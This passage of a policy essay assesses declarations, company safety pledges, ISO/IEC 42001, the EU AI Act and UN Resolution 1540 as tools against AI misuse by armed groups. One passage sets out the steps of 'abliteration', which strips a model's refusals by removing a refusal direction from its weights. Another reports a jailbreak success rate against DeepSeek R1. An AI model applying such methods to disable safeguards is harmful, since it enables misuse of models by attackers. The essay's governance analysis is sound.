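Any state could block the text in Geneva, whereas a government that dislikes a declaration can only decline to sign it. Declarations and company pledges therefore take months to agree instead of decades, but they bind only the governments and companies that choose to join them.

### Declarations on military AI

The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023 and revised it that November. The final text lists ten measures that states should take in their own armed forces. For example, they should review AI weapons for compliance with the laws of war, train the people who use them, test the weapons throughout their service and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways.

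The South China Morning Post reported in November 2023 that 45 countries had joined the United States in endorsing the declaration. By March 2024 there were 54 endorsers, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). China and Russia were not among them. DailyAI's *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI* suggests that they may have objected more to the declaration's US authorship than to its contents. That is plausible for China, which had endorsed a similar text from the Netherlands and South Korea in February 2023.

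Endorsers promise to "release appropriate information" about what they have done, and each decides what is appropriate. There are no inspections or penalties. Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* shows that the first version mentioned exports of military AI. The final version does not. A government could test a target-selecting drone thoroughly, train its own soldiers well and then sell a thousand of the drones to a militia's sponsor without clearly departing from any of the ten measures.

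The text that China endorsed came from the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (RSIS, 2026) compares support for all three summits. The last figure below comes from a later list of endorsers in the *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

| Summit | Outcome | States endorsing | United States | China |
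|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | more than 50 | yes | yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | more than 60 | yes | no |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 | no | no |

Only 35 of the 85 countries at A Coruña signed the joint declaration on military use of AI on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The US and China did not sign, and Russia, India and Israel are also missing from Spain's list of signatories.

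Stricter content does not seem to explain this drop in signatures, though it usually reduces them. The 2026 text is not legally binding, and it omits three of the five core recommendations of REAIM's expert commission, including one for a binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reports delegates as saying that uncertainty about relations between the United States and Europe made some countries hesitate. Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which rely heavily on American protection, are also not on the list of signatories.

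Turkey and Ukraine, which both build armed drones in large numbers, did sign REAIM (2026). Ukraine could sign despite its tests of target-selecting drones because the document calls only for an "appropriate" degree of human involvement, which depends partly on the operational context. The document includes traceability, which negotiators in Geneva later dropped, but it has no rule on transfers. It mentions terrorist groups once in its 28 paragraphs, as groups that might tamper with an army's data.

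Two weeks after A Coruña, the United States, China and dozens of other countries endorsed a declaration at an AI summit in Delhi calling for "secure, trustworthy" AI. The United States and China could both endorse it because it contained no binding steps (AFP, *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps*, 2026).

### What companies promised in Seoul

In May 2024, sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Four more companies joined later, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI.

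Each company promised to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable and to publish a safety framework by February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that level, and to protect unreleased weights from theft. These promises are much more specific than those in either military declaration, but each company sets its own limit and judges whether it has crossed that limit.

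Twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework by the end of 2025. Zhipu and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute were not among them, though Zhipu helped to write one for open-weight models in 2026, more than a year after the deadline. Whether a company has published a framework is a poor guide to how its models behave. In outside tests, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had very weak safeguards, while the institute's Falcon3 was among the safest models.

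The companies can also rewrite their frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI was open about the competitive pressure, but the clause means that one company's carelessness could lead another to weaken its commitments.

Outsiders have found at least one apparent breach. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but published its safety information only weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promises on transparency. Google replied that it had kept them, and nothing further happened.

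*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, gives a rough idea of how companies treat a pledge when nobody checks. It scored 16 companies on whether they had publicly shown that they kept earlier promises, made in 2023 and 2024. The average score was 52% overall but 17% on protecting model weights, where eleven companies scored zero. A company may guard its weights well and keep the details secret, so the low score is clearer evidence of poor disclosure than of poor security, but it means customers and governments cannot tell whether the weights are well protected.

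### The Chinese pledge

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, made their own safety commitments through an industry alliance with close ties to the government. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about their work. The pledge resembles Western ones but has no equivalent of the Seoul promise to hold back a model that is too risky.

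DeepSeek has since become somewhat more open, but its safeguards remained weak. Its 2025 paper on R1 in the journal *Nature* included a long safety evaluation. In September 2025, CAISI used a common jailbreak on R1-0528, a version released five months after the pledge. The model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the test. CAISI is part of the US government, which wants buyers to avoid Chinese models, but British and non-profit testers have since reported similar weaknesses in other Chinese models.

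### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron persuaded governments and companies to sign the same document. The Canadian Prime Minister's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six countries that day (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. A day later, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but no longer included the Japanese company Sakana AI.

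The United States took part in the discussion of Macron's Paris Call but did not sign it. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the document lacks enforcement power.

The text supports this complaint. Developers will support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the same sentence adds "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices". A company that allows no outside testing could argue that none was appropriate. The signatories set no deadlines and no common limit on risk. The French and Dutch versions list "verification" among the urgent priorities and the Canadian version omits the word, but nobody is responsible for carrying it out.

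Developers promise to be able to shut down model operations "within their control". That covers a model they host but not a copy that somebody has downloaded. For signatories that publish weights, such as Mistral, the promise therefore excludes the copies that hostile states and non-state groups could download and run themselves.

The other passage concerns "abliteration", a way of removing a model's refusals without retraining it. It works like this:

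1. Someone gives the model many harmful and many harmless questions and records its internal activity, which is a long list of numbers, for each.
2. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives a direction, *r*, that goes with refusing. They scale *r* to length one.
3. They replace each table of weights *W* that feeds into this activity with *W* − *r**r*ᵀ*W*. The model can then no longer produce activity in the direction *r*, and mostly stops refusing.

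For a small model, the whole process can take less than an hour. Developers who signed in Paris "acknowledge the risk" and the importance of dealing with it while preserving the benefits of open weights, but they do not promise any specific action. That is a missed opportunity, because Hugging Face, where people commonly share such models, also signed and could agree to remove them. Users would probably move to other sites, but fewer casual users would find the models.

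Google and Meta had signed a separate pledge on 29 September, when they joined President Trump, Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk in a White House accord, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Each company will set up internal controls, work with an external auditor and have a board committee read the audit reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The audits are more concrete than anything in the Paris Call, but they check controls that each company designed itself.

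Seven weeks before the Paris meeting, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of leading models and perhaps an international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The Paris Call lists that appeal among earlier efforts but does not repeat its demand for mandatory testing.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

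The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. The standard describes a management system for AI, meaning the policies, responsibilities and checks an organisation uses to run its AI work. ISO's membership is far wider than that of any of the pledges and includes the national standards bodies of Russia, China and Iran.

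A company that wants a certificate first decides which products and departments the certificate will cover. It assesses their risks and effects on people, then states which of 38 listed controls it applies and why it leaves out the others. An outside auditor checks the paperwork, interviews staff and looks for evidence that they follow the procedures. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year.

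The auditor therefore certifies a process. No model has to pass a safety test, and nobody checks who the users are. One control deals with customers, but it is about how the company considers their needs and expectations.

Anthropic obtained the certificate in January 2025. Eight months later it discovered GTG-1002's hacking campaign. The auditors did not necessarily make a mistake, because the certificate covers a company's procedures for assessing and handling misuse, and a company with good procedures can still have a Chinese hacking group among its customers. Good procedures may even have helped Anthropic find the group.

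### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is legally binding on companies that supply AI in the EU. It has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine their developers a year later. The fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is an army or a private contractor. The main reason is that the EU's founding treaties leave national security to each member state. Drone targeting software sold only to armies is therefore outside the Act. If a police force starts using the same software to find suspects, the Act applies to that use.

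Article 53 of the Act exempts developers of open-weight models from writing technical documentation for regulators and customers if the licence is genuinely open. They must still publish a summary of their training data and respect copyright. The exemption ends if a model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Under Article 55, the developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

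Training takes roughly six operations per active weight for each token. A model that uses 60 billion weights at a time and is trained on 30 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × (6 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³), or about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, which is just over the threshold. The largest open-weight models probably exceed it, but a model small enough to fit on a militia's laptop usually does not.

People who adapt an existing model seldom take on its developer's duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, they do so only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Fine-tuning Llama to make Vicuna took less than 0.2% of Llama's training compute, and abliteration takes almost none. Someone who strips a model's safeguards and republishes it would therefore normally not take on these duties.

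The Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market. For a hosted model, such an order works much like the June order to Anthropic, but it would not stop people from using copies of an open-weight model. A Chinese developer with no European customers or assets would also have little reason to pay a fine.

### The four tests

| Instrument | Participation | Content | Detection | Enforcement |
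|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration | 54 states by March 2024; not China or Russia | good practice in a state's own forces; nothing on exports | states report on themselves | none |
| REAIM 2026 | 45 states; not the US, China, Russia, India or Israel | similar, plus audit trails; nothing on transfers | voluntary exchanges | none |
| Seoul commitments | 20 companies, three of them Chinese | each company sets its own limit on risk | outsiders can read the published frameworks | public criticism |
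| Chinese pledge | 17 companies | safety teams, testing and security; no limit on risk | mostly self-reporting | no stated penalty |
| Paris Call | nine states and nine companies on 10 November | outside testing "where appropriate" | shared reports of incidents | none |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | any organisation that pays for an audit | a management process | yearly audits of the parts the company chose | loss of the certificate |
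| EU AI Act | suppliers to the EU market; military use excluded | testing and security for the largest models | regulators can demand documents and test models | fines and withdrawal from the market |

### Those who sign and those who don't

Voluntary standards have a selection problem, because those most willing to sign are usually those who need the least restraint. Suppose four developers' models refuse 95%, 90%, 60% and 10% of harmful requests, and somebody proposes a pledge to refuse at least 80%. The first two developers sign because they already meet the threshold, and the other two stay out. Signatories' models then refuse 92.5% of harmful requests on average, compared with 35% for the rest, so the pledge appears highly effective even though no model has changed.

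With the Political Declaration, the United States was asking other states to accept rules that it already had. The US military had adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020, and several of the declaration's measures repeat them almost word for word, including those on unintended bias, well-defined uses and switching off a system that misbehaves.

Lowering the threshold to 5% would bring in all four developers, but again nothing would change. The pledge helps only if it leads a company to do something it would not otherwise have done, for example if the third developer improves its model from 60% to 80% to get on the list.

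The theory fits states better than it fits AI companies. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments at the summit, and MiniMax joined later. Anthropic has since accused both of copying Claude, MiniMax in February 2026 and Zhipu that September. Doing so would not breach the commitments, which cover how a company protects its own weights but not whether it copies another company's model. Moonshot, which was not among the twenty signatories, removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data before publishing the weights. That did more to limit proliferation than many signatories' frameworks, even if the effect was small.

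Declarations, company pledges and technical standards can affect a group like Boko Haram only by changing what developers build or whom they serve, and most contain very little about customers.

### Evidence that soft standards change behaviour

The strongest evidence that pledges affect what companies do comes from the Seoul deadline. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published safety frameworks before the summit. The other nine of the twelve frameworks came afterwards, several of them in the two weeks before the deadline. Companies such as Amazon and Meta might have written one eventually, but the timing suggests that the pledge at least made them do it sooner.

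Some evidence suggests that frameworks can affect what companies do. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against theft and against help with biological weapons, because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a limit in its framework. Anthropic had adopted that framework in 2023, before the Seoul summit, so the episode is better evidence that written limits affect companies than that international pledges do.

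Voluntary practice has also become law. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for developers of the most capable models to have a safety framework much like those promised in Seoul, and companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. California passed a law in 2025 that requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Legislators could act fairly quickly because companies had already shown what a framework looks like and could hardly claim that producing one was impossible. Breaking a safety promise, which brought Google some bad publicity in 2025, can now lead to a fine.

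Standards can also spread through procurement, though more slowly. Microsoft asks some suppliers of sensitive AI systems for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which gives them a commercial reason to get one even if they would never have done so voluntarily. European standards bodies are writing a separate standard for the AI Act, partly because ISO/IEC 42001 focuses on how an organisation is managed, while the Act focuses on the safety of its products.

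The evidence on the military declarations is mostly about diplomacy. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, by Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, describes REAIM and the Political Declaration as incubators for UN action. The Netherlands and South Korea, which founded REAIM, sponsored General Assembly resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025. The first led many governments to set out their views in a report by the Secretary-General, and the second called for three days of discussion in Geneva in June 2026. This is a first step toward regular reporting, and it included states that had endorsed neither text. CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) expressed hope that the Political Declaration would be a blueprint for a growing consensus. Less than two years later, the United States declined to endorse the REAIM text.

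Declarations can also draw attention to those who stay out. Headlines from A Coruña focused on the absence of the United States and China, but there is no sign that either suffered for it. Embarrassment works best on a lone holdout that wants customers or allies. It probably helped persuade companies that sell to cautious businesses to produce frameworks, but it has much less effect on two great powers that stay out together.

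## Binding states to police non-state actors: Resolution 1540 as a model for AI

A pledge binds only those who sign it, and a group like Boko Haram will not sign one. The best answer is to oblige every state to control the people and companies on its territory. The UN Security Council did this for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in April 2004, when it unanimously adopted Resolution 1540.

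### From A. Q. Khan to Chapter VII

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many governments feared that terrorists would get hold of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Then it emerged that Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, had run a smuggling network that sold centrifuge designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea, partly through private businesses. In October 2003, German and Italian authorities diverted a ship that was taking centrifuge parts to Libya. The Malaysian company that made them claimed it had thought they were for the oil and gas industry. Malaysia had no general law on exporting dual-use goods, and non-proliferation treaties bound only governments.

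The Council acted without waiting for a new treaty. As Chatham House explains in a briefing paper, the Council declared the spread of these weapons a threat to international peace, which let it impose binding rules under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. UN members agree in the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions, so Resolution 1540 also bound states that had never joined the relevant treaties.

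The Security Council adopted the resolution only seven months after the United States proposed the idea, but Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* notes that the text "was not easily adopted" and that over a third of UN members took part in an open debate the week before the vote. Pakistan, then an elected member of the Council, voted for the resolution despite arguing that the Council was a poor choice to oversee non-proliferation because its five veto holders all had nuclear weapons.

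Under the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)*, every state must:

- give no support to non-state actors that try to acquire, make or use these weapons or their means of delivery;
- make such activities a crime for non-state actors, along with attempting, assisting or financing them;
- keep account of the weapons and related materials, guard them, police its borders, and control exports, including by checking who will use the goods.

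Resolution 1540 defines non-state actors broadly enough to include dealers in centrifuge parts as well as terrorists. But the standard states must meet is vague. The resolution requires "appropriate effective" laws, measures or controls in five places and never defines the phrase.

### Twenty-two years of paperwork

States had six months to report on what they had done to implement the resolution. By March 2026, 185 of the 193 UN members had sent a first report, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026), and 157 had named an official as a point of contact. The committee that monitors the resolution contacted all eight states that had not reported in June 2024 and met several of them, according to a United Nations statement by its chair, but the total stayed at 185.

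A state can submit a report without having a working law. The committee also records which of the possible measures each state has taken. In 2022, states had on average taken 61% of the measures for nuclear weapons, 58% for chemical weapons and 50% for biological weapons, according to the Biological Weapons Convention's support unit (BWC ISU, 2022). These figures count measures on record, so enforcement could be considerably worse.

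Biology probably comes last because its materials are cheap, widespread and mostly used for good purposes, and because its treaty has no inspectors. AI is similar in all these respects, so a resolution on AI would probably start closer to the biological figure than the nuclear one.

The gaps exist partly because some governments lack the lawyers and customs officers to do more, and a country with no nuclear industry usually has more urgent problems. The resolution invites richer states to help but does not require it. It also sets no penalty for falling short, so the Council would have to take a new decision to punish a state that does.

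The committee is also weak. The Council renewed the committee's mandate in 2022 for ten years, as WorldECR's *Resolution 1540 renewal ‘shows Security Council flexibility’* (2022) reports, but in March 2026 the committee had no chair and only six of its nine experts. Its December 2025 training course for Latin American and Caribbean contact points was the first in the region since 2016. Any proposal from the experts needs the committee's approval, and one member's objection can block it. The United States complained that a single member had kept the experts away from regional meetings. Russia wants the committee to direct the experts' work strictly.

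The resolution has still had some effect. Malaysia passed a general export control law in 2010, which would have made the centrifuge factory's defence much harder. The clearest failure came in Iraq and Syria, where Islamic State made mustard gas and used it in 2015 and 2016. The resolution bound both governments, but neither controlled the territory where the group worked. The same problem would limit any AI version of the resolution in northern Yemen or north-east Nigeria.

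### What would the controlled item be?

Part of Resolution 1540 already applies to AI. Every state must make it a crime to attempt to develop a chemical weapon, and someone who asks a chatbot how to make nerve gas, intending to make it, is making such an attempt. States must also control "related materials", which include technology on a national control list that could help to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A government could therefore put a model for designing dangerous viruses on its list and control it under the resolution.

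The resolution's controls do not extend to hacking or to most drones. "Means of delivery" covers only unmanned systems "specially designed" to carry nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, which leaves out a farm drone that could spray a poison just as well. Mara Zarka and Sarah Case Lackner argue in VCDNP's *UNSCR 1540* (2024) that states need to implement the resolution more strongly to deal with weaponised drones and other new technologies.

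A new resolution would need a new list of what to control, and each candidate has a problem. Armed groups use ordinary chatbots, and CSIS expects terrorists to rely overwhelmingly on commercial models and open-source tools, but no government will put products with so many innocent users under weapons-style controls.

Governments could instead list only models trained with a great deal of computing power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) defends such thresholds because developers can estimate computing power before training, but often learn what a model can do only afterwards. But better methods steadily lower the computing power needed to reach a given ability. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ operations today and the requirement falls to a third of its previous level each year. After three years, 10²⁶ ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations,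 would be enough, and a threshold fixed at 10²⁶ would miss models trained at that lower level.

Prohibiting conduct, such as using AI to prepare an attack, would be easier because it needs no list. Any duty to guard something still requires one. The table shows how each part of the resolution might carry over to AI.

| Duty in Resolution 1540 | Possible AI version | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
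| Give no support to non-state actors | Give armed groups no models, chips or training for attacks | Some states sponsor such groups |
| Make acquisition and use a crime | Punish the use of AI to prepare an attack, and knowingly supplying a model for one | Proving what the user or supplier intended |
| Account for and guard materials | Protect unreleased weights from theft | Published weights are beyond protection |
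| Police borders and trafficking | Act against sellers of stolen weights and false accounts | Customs officers cannot stop a file |
| Control exports and check end users | Check customers for powerful models and large chip rentals | Front companies and stolen identities |

### What "secure" could mean

Nuclear inspectors can detect missing plutonium by weighing a plant's stock, but copying a model's weights leaves the developer's originals in place. A duty to "account for" weights would therefore have to mean recording who has had access to them and how much data has left the facility.

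Nobody can secure weights that are already public. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) discusses two safeguards that would make a leak less harmful, models that run only on particular hardware and models that users cannot retrain for dangerous tasks, but rates both as technologically immature. The measures it rates as more practical, such as protecting the weights and limiting access to selected users, have to be in place before release.

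A security duty could still cover the strongest unreleased models. Belfield describes a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. A developer at level three can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, while levels four and five are for attacks by states. A rule about non-state actors could reasonably require level three, which costs much less than protection against China or Russia. Belfield reported in September 2024 that no company had reached level three, though some have improved their security since. The duty would fall mainly on the United States and China, where most developers of such models are based.

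### Duties worth copying

The duty to pass criminal laws would be the simplest part of Resolution 1540 to copy. As with autonomous weapons, the useful addition would be an offence of knowingly supplying a model, an account or technical help for an attack. The offence should require knowledge because researchers remove safeguards for legitimate tests and a shopkeeper cannot foresee every use of a laptop.

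Scher describes a similar duty in a draft agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, under which each party "prohibits and prevents" certain AI research. Scher informally estimates that criminal penalties and stigma would cut the effort spent on such research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. That may be plausible for companies with investors and lawyers, but it is little guide to how Boko Haram would respond, because its members already face long prison sentences.

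Customer checks are the AI equivalent of end-user controls. An international duty on every provider to check its customers would make it harder for a group banned by one chatbot company to move to another. But checking everybody would produce far too many false alarms. Suppose a service has 100 million users and 1,000 of them are planning attacks. A system that catches 90% of attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 900 attackers and about 100,000 innocent people, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right. If the provider checked only the 50,000 customers who want its most dangerous functions, and 100 of those were attackers, the same system would flag 90 attackers and about 50 innocent people. Governments should therefore require strict checks for advanced hacking and biology tools and for large rentals of chips, and leave ordinary chatbot users mostly alone.

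Screening DNA orders may be the most useful duty of all, although it doesn't involve AI models. Companies that make synthetic DNA can compare each order with the genes of dangerous viruses and toxins and check who is buying, but in most countries this is still voluntary. Screening works whichever model the buyer used, including an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, because the buyer still needs the physical DNA. However, in 2025 Microsoft researchers showed that AI could redesign toxins so that screening software missed them, and even after a fix the software missed about 3% of the most worrying designs. A buyer could also split an order between companies, which is a good reason to require all of them to screen.

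### Proposals for a wider agreement

The most detailed discussion of joint American and Chinese action is Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of essays from January 2026 by participants in an unofficial dialogue with Tsinghua University. Kyle Chan proposes common rules on what models should refuse, so that attackers cannot pick the country with laxer ones. He also proposes that the two countries share information about people who have tried to misuse AI, and that they set up a hotline, which might prevent retaliation if a group made an attack on one country look as if it came from the other.

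The other essays are more cautious. Michael O'Hanlon supports these steps but doubts they will be enough while the major powers prepare to use the same technologies against each other. Zheng Lefeng argues that the nuclear system rested on control of scarce materials, national obligations to regulate companies, and a firm consensus that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable. AI has no equivalent to those materials, so Zheng would focus on the most catastrophic uses and extend a bilateral understanding through the UN. Tsinghua CISS also considers non-state misuse the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. The newsletter aisafetychina quotes a Chinese expert who calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and prefers narrow areas where both countries clearly share a risk.

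Belfield's proposal would go much further. An international agency would certify each country's regulation of advanced AI, and only certified countries could import the best chips. Belfield models this Secure Chips Agreement on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which promises countries access to peaceful nuclear technology if they forgo nuclear weapons. The agreement would start with a registry of chips, add random audits and later put security features on the chips.

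This would penalize states that do not comply, which Resolution 1540 does not do. The small number of suppliers also helps. Belfield notes that many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers, while each item on the nuclear suppliers' dual-use list has between 6 and 59. But Belfield acknowledges that the plan depends on leading models continuing to need enormous numbers of chips. It would also do nothing about models that people can already download.

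China is a harder problem because, if the agency certified it, the United States would have to sell it the chips it now withholds. Refusing certification would give China even more reason to build its own chips, and as those improved, the threat of exclusion would weaken.

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. Resolution 1540 shows that the UN can move that fast when the Security Council agrees. But only the Council could make such a framework binding on states that do not accept it, and the United States has a veto there. Four days before Guterres's call, President Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

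### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The American and Chinese governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent mainly political and foreign policy officials, which Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls a mismatch. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* recounts that the Geneva channel did not continue after the American administration changed.

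Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart talks on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then spoke of a protocol to keep non-state actors away from the most advanced models, according to clawdbytes (2026), a minor website that cites a CNBC interview. Expectations for the first meeting were low. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* quotes the consultant Paul Triolo, who thought the two sides might try to agree on basic definitions, such as "frontier AI model".

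The main agreement came during Xi's visit to Washington in late September, when the two governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The passages are nearly identical, and neither mentions non-state actors. China's own account of the talks comes closer, referring to jointly preventing the "misuse and abuse" of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*).

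In November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share best practices for testing models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

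Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how this will work. The agreement concerns their own armed forces, not militias or criminals.

So far, the two countries have a place to talk and a way to warn each other. These could develop into Chan's hotline, but the countries have announced no common rules for models, no exchange of information about attackers and no duty to police anyone.

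### Do the great powers share an interest?

There is a good argument that rival states share an interest in keeping dangerous AI capabilities from non-state groups. American and Chinese hospitals are both vulnerable to criminal hackers, and an engineered virus would spread across borders. The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 unanimously a year after its members had split bitterly over the invasion of Iraq.

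Resolution 1540 concerned weapons that almost no government wants to give to a militia, but governments often want their allies to have drones and hackers. Iran arms the Houthis, and the United States armed rebels in Afghanistan in the 1980s and in Syria in the 2010s. Russia has long tolerated ransomware gangs that attack foreigners. In 2015 the UN General Assembly endorsed a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for harmful cyber operations, but the gangs continued their attacks. Russia arrested members of one gang in January 2022, after American requests, but that cooperation ended when Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine a month later.

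An AI agreement modeled on Resolution 1540 should keep its prohibition narrow. If it covered only AI-assisted biological and chemical weapons, it would require states to give up very little, since the resolution already forbids them to help non-state actors get such weapons. An agreement that also covered drones and hacking would address far more of what armed groups do, but the states that matter most would refuse or ignore it.

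A veto can weaken enforcement even after a rule exists. In March 2024 Russia, which was buying North Korean weapons, vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored UN sanctions on North Korea. The sanctions stayed in force, but the panel's monitoring ended. Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, then set up their own monitoring team. A similar team could work for AI, though Russia and China would give its findings less weight than those of a UN panel.

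Sharing data about attackers requires more trust than the United States and China have in each other. Washington accuses Chinese companies of copying American models, and it planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with Xi in September, according to The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports*. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent described some Chinese models as "dangerous" and said they were being used in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, 2026). If Anthropic told Beijing how it had detected a hacking group that worked for Beijing, the next attack would be harder to detect.

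Cryptography can reduce this risk. Suppose an American and a Chinese company each have a list of banned accounts, and want to know only which phone numbers appear on both:

1. The American company turns each number *x* into a scrambled value *h*(*x*), raises it to a secret power *a* and sends the result, *h*(*x*)^*a*, after dividing by a large prime and keeping the remainder.
2. The Chinese company raises this to its own secret power *b*, which gives *h*(*x*)^(*ab*), and sends it back. The two then do the same with the Chinese list in the opposite order.
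3. A number on both lists produces the same final value, because *ab* = *ba*. The companies learn which numbers match but cannot read the rest.

This keeps most of each list secret, but it does not stop cheating. A government could add dissidents' phone numbers to its company's list and learn whether the other company had banned them. The companies would need some evidence that an entry belonged to an attacker, which brings back part of the original problem. They could start with less sensitive material, such as methods that criminals have already used in public.

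### Rules made by those who already have the technology

Poorer states can reasonably object to this approach. Under the NPT, five countries kept their nuclear weapons and promised to pursue disarmament, and more than half a century later they still have them. Resolution 1540 then required other governments to pass specific kinds of laws. An AI agreement between Washington and Beijing could repeat the pattern, with the two countries that own most of the computing power deciding who else may have it.

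Qi Haotian, another contributor to the Brookings essays, warns that controls focused on restriction could raise barriers for late-developing economies and widen the technology gap. A strict non-proliferation rule would probably first restrict open-weight models, the models these countries can run themselves.

Supporters of such rules can reply that poorer countries also suffer from misuse. Qi also notes that many of them are more exposed to cybercrime and less able to respond. Nigeria has no control over the American and Chinese companies whose chatbots Boko Haram reportedly used, but it could invoke a binding duty on those companies' governments if one existed.

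The reply is strongest for the duties that would fall mainly on rich countries. A country with no unreleased weights would have none to guard, and the big providers would do most of the customer checks. The reply is weakest for chip agreements and limits on open release, which would take something away from countries that had no part in creating the risk. A fair agreement would exempt models that are already widely available and fund the laws and investigators it requires. Resolution 1540 left that help to the goodwill of richer states, and its record after 22 years is a good reason to write the funding into the agreement.
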